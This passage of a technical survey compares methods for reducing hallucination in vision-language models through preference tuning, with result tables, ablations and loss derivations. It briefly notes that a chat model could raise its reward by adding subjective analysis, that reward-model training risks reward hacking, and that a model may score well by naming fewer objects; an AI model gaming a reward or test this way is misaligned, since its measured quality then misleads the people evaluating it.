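where γ = 5 and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. Dividing by N stops the length of an answer from determining its score. In an answer with 60 unchanged tokens and 4 corrected ones, N is 60 + 5 × 4 = 80. The four corrected tokens then carry 20/80, or 25%, of the total weight, instead of about 6%. Training took less than an hour on eight A100 processors.

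| Measure | Muffin | RLHF-V | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench: answers with an object error | 50.5% | 12.2% | 76% |
| Object HalBench: object mentions that are wrong | 24.5% | 7.5% | 69% |
| MHumanEval: answers with an object error | 33.6% | 21.9% | 35% |
| MHumanEval: answers with a position error | 16.4% | 7.5% | 54% |
| MHumanEval: answers with a number error | 26.0% | 14.4% | 45% |
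| MHumanEval: answers with any error | 74.7% | 55.5% | 26% |
| MMHal-Bench, judged by people: answers with any error | 68.8% | 52.1% | 24% |

The summary of the RLHF-V paper reports a 34.8% reduction in the hallucination rate, counting only object errors on MHumanEval. The reduction for errors of any kind was about 26%.

### Why the two measures disagree

Judging by Object HalBench, RLHF-V nearly solved the problem of hallucination, but human annotators still found an error in more than half of its answers. The results differ partly because the annotators also marked wrong positions, numbers and other details. In addition, an answer with three errors still counts as flawed if training removes two of them.

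Even for objects alone, the annotators found a much smaller improvement than Object HalBench showed. They could mark invented objects of any type, whereas Object HalBench covers only COCO's 80. Two thirds of their samples were questions from MMHal-Bench, many of which need only a short answer, while Object HalBench consists entirely of requests for detailed descriptions. Many prompts in RLHF-V's correction data also asked for detailed descriptions, so its training was close to the Object HalBench test, although Yu and colleagues made sure that none of these prompts had the same wording as the test prompts.

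Naming fewer objects would also lower the Object HalBench rate. Yu and colleagues report no object counts for Muffin, but they found that GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per answer as RLHF-V, with a similar share of flawed answers (13.6% for GPT-4V and 12.2% for RLHF-V). RLHF-V also scored lower than Muffin for detailed description on LLaVA-Bench (75.3 against 79.7). The human judges' figure of 55.5% is the better guide to how often an answer contains a mistake.

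### How much came from the corrections

Besides preference tuning, Yu and colleagues made two other changes in going from Muffin to RLHF-V. They fine-tuned the model on the short-answer dataset VQAv2 and stopped cropping training images at random. Their ablations, which leave out one part of the recipe at a time, help to separate the effects of these changes. The table gives their MHumanEval results as numbers of flawed answers out of 146, converted from percentages.

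| Version | Object errors | Position errors | Number errors | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 49 | 24 | 38 | 109 |
| Fine-tuned on VQAv2 only | 50 | 25 | 25 | 95 |
| With ordinary DPO on the corrections | 32 | 17 | 17 | 84 |
| With the weighted loss (RLHF-V) | 32 | 11 | 21 | 81 |

Fine-tuning on VQAv2 alone accounts for 14 of the 28 answers that RLHF-V corrected. It did not reduce invented objects but greatly improved counting, probably because VQAv2 contains many counting questions. A fair estimate of what the preference step added therefore starts from 95 flawed answers, not 109.

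The corrections then brought the total down to 81. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, that drop isn't significant at the usual 5% level, but the drop in object errors, from 50 answers to 32, is. Yu and colleagues don't report Object HalBench results for the version tuned only on VQAv2. However, that version invented objects as often as Muffin did, so most of the fall from 50.5% to 12.2% probably came from the corrections.

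The evidence for the weighted loss is weaker. It produced only three fewer flawed answers than ordinary DPO, with fewer position errors but more number errors, and a difference that small could be due to chance in a test of this size. Keeping random cropping during training left 87 flawed answers instead of 81, which is also a small difference.

Yu and colleagues also claim that RLHF-V is less likely than GPT-4V to invent objects because they fit a familiar scene, such as people in a street. For each of four scenes, they took ten common objects and compared how often models invented them in that scene and in all pictures. RLHF-V's average rate rose from 3.9% overall to 5.6% in the matching scene, and LLaVA-1.5's from 21.8% to 31.0%. RLHF-V's rise is much smaller in percentage points, but both rates rose by a little over 40% in relative terms, so the scene seems to influence the two models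 about equally. GPT-4V's rate nearly doubled, which supports the claim that RLHF-V is less affected than GPT-4V.

### Marking errors without correcting them

Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, had ten annotators read 16,000 descriptions that InstructBLIP had written for 4,000 COCO photographs. The annotators marked each stretch of text as accurate, inaccurate, unclear or "analysis", meaning subjective comment such as a remark about the lively atmosphere. Training on these labels, which required no pairs of answers, made the accurate stretches more probable and the inaccurate ones less probable than in the original model.

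Excluding analysis, the share of words that people judged truthful in descriptions of 50 new photographs rose from 71% to 83%. The researchers noticed that the descriptions had also become slightly more generic.

Their results on subjective analysis show how easily feedback can have side effects. When they trained the model to avoid analysis as well as errors, the truthful share was 70%, no better than before. They suspect this happened because the analysis was usually the last sentence. A model that avoids the closing sentence may keep describing the picture after it has run out of accurate things to say. They also found that a reward model trained to treat analysis as accurate gave it very high scores, so a chat model could have raised its reward by analysing more and describing less.

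Yu and colleagues object that marks like these don't show the model what it should have written. The concern is reasonable, but the two projects used different base models and tests, so their results can't show how much the missing corrections matter.

### Larger collections of human labels

MM-RLHF, from 2025, is far bigger than either of the 2023 collections. Zhang and colleagues chose about 30,000 questions, including roughly 24,000 about images, 4,200 about video and 2,000 that tested safety. More than 50 annotators spent two months judging the answers. They scored each one for faithfulness to the image, helpfulness and ethics, ranked the answers overall, and wrote down their reasons. This produced over 120,000 ranked pairs. If all the answers to a question were equally poor, the annotators wrote a correct one, and if all were equally good, they put deliberate errors into one.

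The researchers used a form of DPO that gives more weight to pairs with a clear difference in quality. The table shows the results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

| Category | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | LLaVA-Bench score | 90.7 | 97.9 |
| Conversation | WildVision win rate | 15.2% | 37.2% |
| Safety | Unsafe behaviour, average of several tests | 40.2% | 13.9% |
| Hallucination | MMHal-Bench, flawed answers | 38.5% | 38.5% |
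| Hallucination | MMHal-Bench, average score | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| Hallucination | CHAIRs, descriptions with an absent object | 44.0% | 41.7% |
| Hallucination | CHAIRi, wrong object mentions | 8.5% | 7.7% |
| Video | VideoChatGPT score | 2.87 | 3.22 |
| Reading text | OCRBench score | 62.3 | 69.3 |
| High-resolution images | MME-RealWorld accuracy, English | 48.4% | 47.0% |

The table hardly supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that hallucination was among the areas that improved notably. The rate of flawed answers on MMHal-Bench didn't change, although the average score rose, much as it had with LLaVA-RLHF. Hallucination rates also changed little in two smaller models. Conversation and safety improved far more.

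One likely reason is that the ranked answers came from much stronger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models tend to make different mistakes from a 7-billion-parameter model, so the rejected answers would seldom have contained the errors that training needed to remove from LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The overall ranking also combined faithfulness with helpfulness and ethics, so a more faithful answer could rank below a more helpful one.

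Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to write a critique before giving a score, using expanded versions of the annotators' written comments. It picked the better answer in 85% of 170 test pairs, compared with 75% for a version that learned only to score and 74% for GPT-4o. Accuracy reached 93% when the model was given the human comments at test time.

Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Align Anything*, found a similar benefit for annotators, who agreed more often when they had written critiques of the answers. Their collection of 200,000 items covers text, images, audio and video, with labels from people and AI models working together. When ten annotators compared pairs of answers, they agreed 73.2% of the time for text alone but only 62.5% when the question included an image. With critiques, the second figure rose to 70.5%. This supports Yu and colleagues' complaint that a bare ranking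 of answers about images is ambiguous.

Ji and colleagues also used the critiques to train a separate model to write its own. LLaVA-1.5-7B revised its answers using that model's critiques, and the revised versions served as the chosen answers in preference pairs. DPO on these pairs raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's LLaVA-Bench score from 90.0 to 97.4, while DPO on ordinary preferences lowered it to 88.2. The paper reports no hallucination test for this experiment, so the result does not show that the model became more accurate. *InterMT* (2025) extends human labelling to conversations with several turns.

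Careful labelling is slow. For MM-RLHF, annotators spent more than eight minutes on average on each question that called for a long answer. *DA-DPO* (2026) describes both human annotation and running large models to replace it as prohibitively expensive, and says this has led researchers to look for cheaper automatic methods.

### When corrections are worth more than rankings

Yu and colleagues made the most direct comparison by replacing their corrections with 2,200 of the rankings collected for LLaVA-RLHF. About 200 corrections lowered the hallucination rate as much as the 2,200 rankings. At 30 cents each, those rankings would have cost about $660, so the corrections were cheaper if each cost less than $3.30. Yu and colleagues don't report what they spent, but $3.30 would pay for several minutes of work at many wage levels.

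The comparison somewhat favoured corrections, however, because the corrected answers came from Muffin, the model being tuned, while the ranked answers came from a different model. When Yu and colleagues used the Muffin corrections to tune LLaVA, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms. At least part of the advantage therefore seems to come from correcting the tuned model's own mistakes, and ranking that model's own answers might have narrowed the gap.

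The mathematics of DPO gives a reason to expect this, because an answer that the base model would almost never write stays very rare even when its reward is high. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) tested 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised and found that ordinary DPO barely changed the model's probability of producing them. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) likewise found that a model's main hallucinations remained dominant after training on answers it was unlikely to produce. Unlike a complete rewrite, a correction that only changes "three loaves" to "two loaves" avoids this problem, because the rest of the sentence is the model's own.

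Corrections should therefore help most when the model's answers are long and mostly right, the errors are confined to a few words, and the budget covers only a few hundred or thousand labels. Their value also depends on how much detail the model can make out in an image. When Yu and colleagues trained RLHF-V to imitate 1,200 detailed descriptions by GPT-4V, it mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of flawed answers rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. If a detail is too small for the model to make out, an annotator would probably do better to delete a false claim about it than to replace it with the true one.

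Rankings are more useful for qualities that belong to the answer as a whole. Changing a few words can't turn an accurate caption into a reply to the user's question, or teach a model when to stop. A reward model trained on rankings can also score new answers throughout training, which let Sun and colleagues use 10,000 comparisons to train on 72,000 prompts, but this approach risks reward hacking. MM-RLHF's rule of writing a correct answer only when every candidate is poor is a sensible compromise, but its benefit is unknown because Zhang and colleagues didn't test it separately. None of these studies properly compared the kinds of label by giving annotators the same answers and the same amount of time for each.

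## Preference tuning from automatic feedback and constructed errors

Many newer methods make preference pairs automatically, so they need a way to decide which of two answers is more faithful to the image. A model can check the answers, an editor model can add or remove errors, or a program can score each answer.

### Checking answers claim by claim

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, used only open models to make their pairs:

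1. The model being tuned answers the same prompt several times, with random sampling so that the answers differ.
2. A language model splits each answer into factual claims and leaves out opinions.
3. A labelling model looks at the picture and answers a yes/no question about each claim.
4. Each answer loses a point for every claim to which the labelling model considers "no" more likely than "yes".
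5. Two answers with different scores form a pair, with at most two pairs per prompt.

In the earlier photograph, a woman stands to the left of a bicycle outside a bakery. One answer gets her position right but counts three loaves instead of two, so it scores −1. Another puts her on the right and adds a dog, so it scores −2. The first becomes the chosen answer despite its mistake. The researchers repeated the procedure with the updated model for four rounds of 4,000 prompts each.

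Splitting the answers into claims made the labels much better. People agreed with 66.7% of the preference pairs when LLaVA-NeXT-34B gave each answer a single overall score, and with 96.7% when it checked the claims. This test was lenient, because a pair passed if the chosen answer was at least as good as the rejected one. But training LLaVA-1.5-7B on the claim-check pairs also led to fewer errors, with a wrong object in 20.6% of its Object HalBench descriptions, compared with 53.1% after training on the overall-score pairs.

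*Self-reflection* removes the separate labelling model. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* relies on the fact that a model often denies its own hallucinations when asked about them directly. For example, LLaVA-1.5-7B mentions a potted plant when describing a living room, then answers "no" when asked whether the picture contains one. The model writes three descriptions per picture, and those with fewer "no" answers are preferred.

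The researchers checked 100 of these short answers by hand for each of two models. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, "no" was correct 94% of the time for objects, 80% for attributes and 77% for relations. But the method can't find a mistake that the model repeats in its short answer, and it uses GPT-4 to write the questions about attributes and relations.

### Asking a stronger model to choose

Silkie, a 2023 version of Qwen-VL-Chat, was tuned on VLFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4V rated answers from several models. For the bakery photograph, GPT-4V might prefer one model's accurate description to another model's description that adds a dog. Yu and colleagues found that people agreed with 92.3% of VLFeedback's pairs. But LLaVA-1.5-7B named a wrong object in 37.9% of its descriptions after training on VLFeedback, compared with 20.6% after training on the same amount of data from the claim-checked pairs.

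*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) combines a strong judge with the tuned model's own answers. In its method, ViPSy, the model captions a picture several times, and an image generator draws a new picture from each caption. Qwen2.5-VL-72B compares the new pictures with the original and lists the content they share. The model then writes eight descriptions with this list as a hint, and the judge picks the best and worst. In one pair, the chosen description correctly places a bicycle on the left, while the rejected one puts it on the right and invents a second bicycle.

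The hint is absent during DPO, so the model must learn to produce the better description from the picture alone. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ViPSy lowered the share of descriptions with a wrong object from 51.3% to 4.0% on Object HalBench and from 36.8% to 9.6% on AMBER.

### Adding errors or correcting them

POVID starts with correct answers from LLaVA's instruction data and has GPT-4V write plausible errors into them. *CLIP-DPO* (Ouali, Bulat and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar edit by GPT-4. The original caption describes a black dog in an orange vest standing on grass, and the edited one adds a small orange ball near the dog's feet. In a preference pair, the original would be chosen and the edited version rejected. Writing in the error guarantees a known difference between the two captions, but the model being tuned may never have been likely to add a ball by mistake.

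Papers often group HA-DPO with POVID, but it works in the opposite direction. The model writes an answer and GPT-4 corrects the mistakes. If the model wrongly wrote "to the right of a bicycle", that version would be rejected and the corrected "to the left of a bicycle" would be chosen. OPA-DPO (2025) also uses corrections, made by GPT-4V. It first trains the model to imitate the corrected answers and good reference answers, then applies DPO.

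### Scoring answers with a detector or CLIP

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) uses CHAIRi to choose between two answers from the same model. Its method, CHAIR-DPO, runs an object detector on the picture and treats an object as hallucinated if an answer mentions it but the detector did not find it. In one example about a football player, "He is passing the ball to a teammate" is preferred to an answer that mentions a bench. The researchers discarded ties, which removed nearly 90% of the data and left 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

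The weaknesses of CHAIRi carry over to these labels. In the earlier example, CHAIR-DPO would rank caption C above caption A, although both contain the same mistake.

In CLIP-DPO, small MobileVLM-v2 models write several captions for each picture, and CLIP scores how well each caption matches the picture. Ouali and colleagues kept pairs of captions with similar lengths but clearly different scores. In one pair, the preferred caption describes a man in an orange shirt kicking a ball, while the rejected one describes a group of people kicking it. For another 50,000 of the 750,000 pairs, a language model wrote a correct and an incorrect answer to a question.

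A test of CLIP as a judge used false captions to which LLaVA-1.5-7B assigned a higher probability than to the true ones. CLIP scored the true caption higher in 83% of the cases with an invented object, but in as few as 59% for another type of error, not far above chance. CSR (Calibrated Self-Rewarding) also uses CLIP, but combines its score with the probability that the model being tuned assigns to each sentence. In the bakery example, CSR would select a description without the dog if it had the higher combined score.

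### Headline results

The table shows the share of descriptions that mention at least one object that isn't in the image, before and after tuning. The figures for Silkie, HA-DPO, POVID, RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO come from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, and the others come from each method's own paper. The amounts of training data are approximate, and are given in prompts for Silkie and RLAIF-V and in pairs or training samples for the others.

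| Method | Base model | Training data | Object HalBench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silkie | Qwen-VL-Chat | 80,000 | 36.0% → 25.3% | 31.0% → 29.0% |
| HA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6,000 | 55.7% → 54.0% | 34.7% → 35.6% |
| POVID | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 17,000 | 55.7% → 50.7% | 34.7% → 34.3% |
| RLAIF-V | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 16,000 | 55.7% → 16.0% | 34.7% → 16.2% |
| OPA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4,800 | 55.7% → 13.0% | 34.7% → 11.6% |
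| CLIP-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 750,000 | – | 36.4% → 16.6% |
| CHAIR-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70,000 | 47.4% → 8.6% | 35.0% → 14.7% |
| Self-reflection | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46,600 | 53.6% → 4.7% | 36.4% → 10.3% |

Small differences between methods mean little, because retests of the same method vary. Nam and Jeong measured 39.0% for HA-DPO and 31.6% for POVID on Object HalBench, far below the 54.0% and 50.7% in the table. RLAIF-V did much better than either method in both sets of tests.

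Yu and colleagues report figures for RLAIF-V of 54.5% before tuning and 10.5% after, a relative fall of 80.7%. Human annotators found a much smaller improvement on MHumanEval, which covers all types of error. The share of flawed answers fell from 67.1% to 44.5%, about a third.

The 12-billion-parameter version started from OmniLMM-12B, which also labelled its own answers. In the human evaluation, its flawed answers fell from 77 out of 146 (52.7%) to 52 (35.6%) after tuning. GPT-4V gave 67 flawed answers, but with so few answers in the test, the difference between it and the tuned model could be due to chance.

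*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method, EMPO, reduced hallucination rates even more, by 85.9% on Object HalBench and 49.8% on MMHal-Bench. EMPO gives extra weight to words about objects and adds preference pairs in which the picture or the question differs. The introduction describes the reductions as gains over DPO, but the results show they are relative to untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B. The rates fell from 52.3% to 7.2% and from 52.7% to 25.6%, reductions of 86.2% and 51.4%, which are slightly larger than the paper claims.

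Ordinary DPO on the same 81,000 RLAIF-V items lowered the rates to 19.1% and 36.6%, and EMPO's rates were 63% and 30% lower than those. The source of the pairs may matter more than the loss, since ordinary DPO with RLAIF-V data did better on Object HalBench than EMPO with POVID data (19.1% against 38.1%). But the RLAIF-V set was nearly five times as large, which may explain part of the gap.

### Can a model learn from answers it would never write?

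*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* argues that, because of the KL penalty, a model learns little from a chosen answer it would almost never produce. The penalty depends on the ratio π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) for the answers that the tuned model writes. If π₀ gives an answer a probability near zero, making it common under π produces a huge ratio and a large penalty. The model that best balances reward and penalty therefore keeps the answer rare.

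DPO doesn't compute this penalty directly, but its updates can stop too early for the same reason. A pair's influence on each update is proportional to σ(−margin), which starts at 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1 and the chosen answer's probability starts at e⁻¹⁰⁰. If training raises it to e⁻⁴⁰ and leaves the rejected answer's probability unchanged, the margin is 0.1 × 60 = 6. Since σ(−6) is about 0.0025, the pair now has almost no influence, yet the model would still practically never write the chosen answer.

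Any long answer has a tiny probability as a whole, so the researchers used per-token averages. On the 200 revised answers mentioned earlier, ordinary DPO left the tuned 7-billion-parameter model close to its base, with an average KL divergence of 0.039. Adding OPA-DPO's imitation step before DPO raised the divergence to 0.371. The step also improved LLaVA-1.5-7B's results, as the table shows.

| Training on 4,800 samples | AMBER | Object HalBench |
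|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 55.7% |
| Imitation only | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 23.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 11.6% | 13.0% |

Combining imitation with DPO works best, but the table doesn't show that imitation made the pairs learnable. DPO lowered the AMBER rate by 12.1 percentage points without the imitation step and by 11.6 points after it, so the two steps may have helped independently.

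Other methods have reduced hallucination with outside data. CLIP-DPO more than halved LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER rate using captions from MobileVLM-v2 models. HSA-DPO, which trains on corrections by GPT-4 and GPT-4V without an imitation step, reached 13.4% on AMBER with LLaVA-1.5-13B, close to OPA-DPO's 12.8%. Yu and colleagues found that pairs made for OmniLMM-12B reduced hallucination in four other models, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM.

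In *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,700 of RLHF-V's human-corrected pairs, which came from other models. Ordinary DPO lowered the AMBER rate from 34.7% to 22.9%. Their method, UE-DPO, lowered it to 17.4% by putting more weight on words in the chosen answer that the model fails to connect to the picture. Some of the difficulty of training on other models' answers may therefore come from the loss function.

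Nam and Jeong ran the clearest comparison. They kept the pictures and hints the same and changed only the model that wrote the candidate descriptions used to tune LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their score is the average of five error measures from Object HalBench and AMBER, so lower is better.

| Source of the descriptions | Average error score |
|---|---|
| No tuning | 25.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B itself | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.2 |
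| GPT-5 mini | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 16.0 |

Tuning on descriptions from stronger models cut the error score by 37% to 56%, compared with 85% for tuning on LLaVA-1.5-7B's own descriptions. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so a difference in style between chosen and rejected answers is unlikely to explain the gap. The stronger models may have made fewer of the mistakes that LLaVA-1.5-7B needed to unlearn.

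On balance, a model's own answers are the better source of preference pairs, but outside answers can still help considerably. The OPA-DPO paper's claim that a model can never learn certain answers holds only if the model gives them zero probability, and language models normally give every token some probability.

### Smaller gains on newer base models

Gains tend to shrink when the base model is stronger. The table compares each method on different base models. It shows the share of Object HalBench descriptions with a wrong object for self-reflection and UE-DPO, and the average error score used above for ViPSy.

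| Method | Base model | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection (2025) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.6 | 4.7 | 91% |
| | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 17.3 | 4.9 | 72% |
| | LLaVA-LLaMA3-8B | 12.1 | 7.7 | 36% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.1 | 11.5 | 24% |
| ViPSy (2026) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.2 | 3.7 | 85% |
| | Kimi-VL-A3B | 11.5 | 8.7 | 24% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.5 | 8.2 | 14% |
| | InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7 | 6.8 | 22% |
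| | mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 6.7 | 5.8 | 12% |
| UE-DPO (2026) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.7 | 13.7 | 75% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.2 | 16.7 | 61% |

A low starting rate is only part of the explanation. LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B started at similar rates, but self-reflection helped LLaVA-NeXT-7B far more. The researchers also gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B fewer trainable weights, which may have limited how much it could change.

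A newer model can still improve a lot if it starts with many errors, as Qwen2.5-VL-3B did. However, ordinary DPO lowered its Object HalBench rate only to 30.6% and raised its MMHal-Bench rate slightly, from 49% to 52%. UE-DPO lowered the MMHal-Bench rate to 41%. All the newer base models in the table are fairly small and open, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

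### Errors passed on by the labelling model

If a labelling model mistakes a scooter for a motorcycle, a model tuned on its labels learns to prefer the mistake. The choice of labelling model can determine whether tuning helps. Ouali and colleagues tuned MobileVLM-v2 1.7B on labels from several versions of CLIP. Its AMBER Score, 81.4 before tuning, rose to 85.3 with labels from the best version but fell to 79.8 with labels from the smaller ViT-L/14 version.

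Even with the best version, the share of AMBER descriptions that mentioned an object absent from the image rose from 8.9% to 10.8% for MobileVLM-v2 1.7B and from 11.1% to 13.1% for the 3B model. These models already made few such errors, so noisy labels may have done more harm than good.

Self-reflection has a similar problem with relations, where the model's "no" answers were right only 77% of the time. After tuning, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on AMBER's relation questions fell from 73.9% to 64.5%. Wrong labels could be one cause of the drop, but the model had also become much more likely to answer "no".

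Nam and Jeong report that their usual judge made the same choice as Qwen3-VL-30B in 98.4% of cases and as GPT-5 mini in 95.8%. The labels therefore depend little on which of these models is the judge, but the models could share errors, and only a check by people could show how many labels are correct.

### Training and testing on the same measure

CHAIR-DPO chooses its training answers with CHAIRi and COCO's 80 object types, the same types that CHAIR and Object HalBench use for testing. A model could do well on these tests while still making errors they don't cover. AMBER, with its larger vocabulary, is a somewhat more independent test. CHAIR-DPO's relative improvement was 82% on Object HalBench but 58% on AMBER.

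That gap alone doesn't prove that the model adapted to the measure, because RLAIF-V has a similar gap (71% and 53%) without using CHAIR for its labels. A human evaluation covering all kinds of error would be more informative. CHAIR-DPO's coverage on AMBER also fell from 51.7% to 46.6%, so the model may partly have learned to name fewer objects. Lee examined this possibility by comparing CHAIR-DPO, RLAIF-V, CSR and HA-DPO at equal coverage.

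### Pairs that differ in length or style

Ranking answers by their number of errors favours short ones, so Yu and colleagues dropped pairs with very short chosen answers until the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers differed by less than one word. Self-reflection also ranks by the number of errors, which reduced hallucination more than ranking by the share of wrong claims. Self-reflection's coverage on AMBER fell only from 51.4% to 50.2%, so shorter descriptions are unlikely to explain most of its improvement.

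Differences in style can mislead a model even when the chosen answers are more accurate. When Yu and colleagues replaced some of the chosen answers with human-corrected ones, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench after training rose from 10.1% to 25.7%. They suspect the model learned superficial differences in wording, although the human-corrected answers were also further from what the model would normally write.

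Wu and colleagues had a related problem when they used GPT-4o mini to edit questions for their pairs. The edited questions differed in style from the originals, and performance dropped. The researchers then checked that each edited question had a different meaning but the same sentence structure as the original, so that the model could not tell the two apart by grammar alone.

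## Checking that training makes the model use the image

If a model can tell chosen answers from rejected ones by their wording alone, preference tuning may not make it use the image. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MDPO* by tuning two versions of Bunny-v1.0-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 of the preference pairs made for Silkie, whose answers came from twelve models. One version trained with the images and the other with only the questions and answers. On MMHal-Bench, the version trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better.

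### What the no-image control shows

The result suggests that ordinary DPO learned from the text of these pairs and gained nothing from the pictures. However, DPO with pictures improved Bunny only slightly. It raised the average score from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6 and lowered the share of flawed answers from 58% to 56%, a difference of about two answers out of 96.

The control doesn't show that the tuned model ignores pictures when it answers, since the base model had already learned to use them. It also doesn't show that DPO always fails in this way. Answers from twelve models differ in style as well as accuracy, so their text contains far more clues for training to pick up than a pair that differs only in "three loaves" and "two loaves".

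Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, give a formula that helps to explain how DPO can bypass the picture. Let m be the picture, q the question, and y⁺ and y⁻ the chosen and rejected answers. Then

log π(y⁺ | m, q) − log π(y⁻ | m, q) = T + V

T = log π(y⁺ | q) − log π(y⁻ | q)

V = log(π(y⁺ | m, q) / π(y⁺ | q)) − log(π(y⁻ | m, q) / π(y⁻ | q))

T is the model's preference when it has only the question, and V is how much adding the image changes that preference. The DPO loss depends only on T + V, so training can lower the loss by changing either term.

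Suppose a model is asked how many loaves are in a bakery window, and the right answer is "two". The table uses invented values for the model's preference for "two" over "three". The last column assumes that a second photograph, showing three loaves, shifts the preference equally far in the other direction.

| Model | T | V | Preference for "two" when the picture shows two | Preference for "two" when it shows three |
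|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Tuned through the text | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Tuned through the picture | −1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −3.5 |

Both tuned models get the first photograph right and have the same DPO loss. The model tuned through the text also answers "two" for the second photograph, which is wrong, although the untuned model got that photograph right.

### Changing the picture instead of the answer

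The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, mDPO, keeps the answer fixed and changes the picture. If m⁻ is the wrong picture, the new term is

L(image) = −log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | m, q) / π₀(y⁺ | m, q)) − β log(π(y⁺ | m⁻, q) / π₀(y⁺ | m⁻, q)) )

This loss has the same form as the DPO loss. It falls when tuning raises the chosen answer's probability more with the right picture than with the wrong one. Because the answer's wording is the same in both cases, the model can't lower the loss using the text alone. The wrong picture, m⁻, is a random crop of less than 20% of the original.

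They also add an anchor, to stop the chosen answer's probability from falling:

L(anchor) = −log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | m, q) / π₀(y⁺ | m, q)) − δ )

By default, δ is 0. In the earlier DPO example, two models had the same loss even though the log-probability of the chosen answer had risen by 2 in one and fallen by 2 in the other. The anchor distinguishes them because it is 0.60 for the first and 0.80 for the second. It can't guarantee that the probability won't fall, because mDPO adds it to the other two terms, which can outweigh it.

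The table shows what each part contributed for Bunny. The last column gives the share of Object HalBench descriptions with a wrong object.

| Training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench, flawed answers | Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| Plain DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO and image term | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| All three (mDPO) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

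The image term helped more than the anchor, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate gains. About half of mDPO's lead over plain DPO on MMHal-Bench came from the 12 questions with false premises, where the average score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a wrong object fell from 58.9% under plain DPO to 37.7% under mDPO, but descriptions also became less complete, with coverage falling from 74.1% to 67.4%.

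### Choosing the wrong picture

The image term works best when the wrong picture is hard to tell from the right one. When Wang and colleagues replaced the crop with an unrelated picture, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 27.0% to 40.7%. A model can probably recognise an unrelated picture from its general appearance, without checking any detail in the answer.

*RE-ALIGN* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore retrieves a similar picture from the training set. It blanks out the parts of a good answer that depend on the original picture, then has a model fill the gaps using the similar one. For the bakery photograph, a picture of another shop might produce "a man in a green raincoat". The refilled answer serves as the rejected answer, and the similar picture as the rejected picture.

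Other methods alter the original picture. For PEA-DPO, Feng and colleagues cover a random 9% of it, repeat this 30 times and keep the version that CLIP scores as least similar to the original. After training with these pictures, 10.3% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER descriptions included a wrong object, compared with 12.3% after training with black pictures and 14.1% after training with pictures that had 30% of their area masked in blocks.

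*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses an image-editing model to change one detail of a picture, such as the colour of a raincoat, and rewrites the answer to match. The edited pictures had an average CLIP similarity of 94.7 to the originals, compared with 72.9 for pictures generated from text. Generated pictures often differ from the originals in style or background, which a model could use as a shortcut.

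Yang and colleagues point out that even a carefully altered picture creates a problem for the image term. If software covers only the bicycle in the bakery photograph, "a woman in a green raincoat beside a bicycle" is still partly true. The image term lowers the probability of the whole description given the altered picture, including the correct words about the woman. They argue that this makes models briefer and less willing to describe details.

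Their own method, HII-DPO, avoids this by using the altered picture as the input. The tuned model describes a scene with an object missing, and an object detector checks each sentence. The chosen and rejected answers begin the same way, then diverge at one sentence, where only the rejected answer mentions something that isn't there.

### Symmetric pairs

*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* raises a mathematical objection to mDPO's image term. In the derivation of DPO, the normalizing factor Z cancels because both answers belong to the same input. When the images differ, a term β log(Z(m, q) / Z(m⁻, q)) should remain inside σ, but mDPO omits it.

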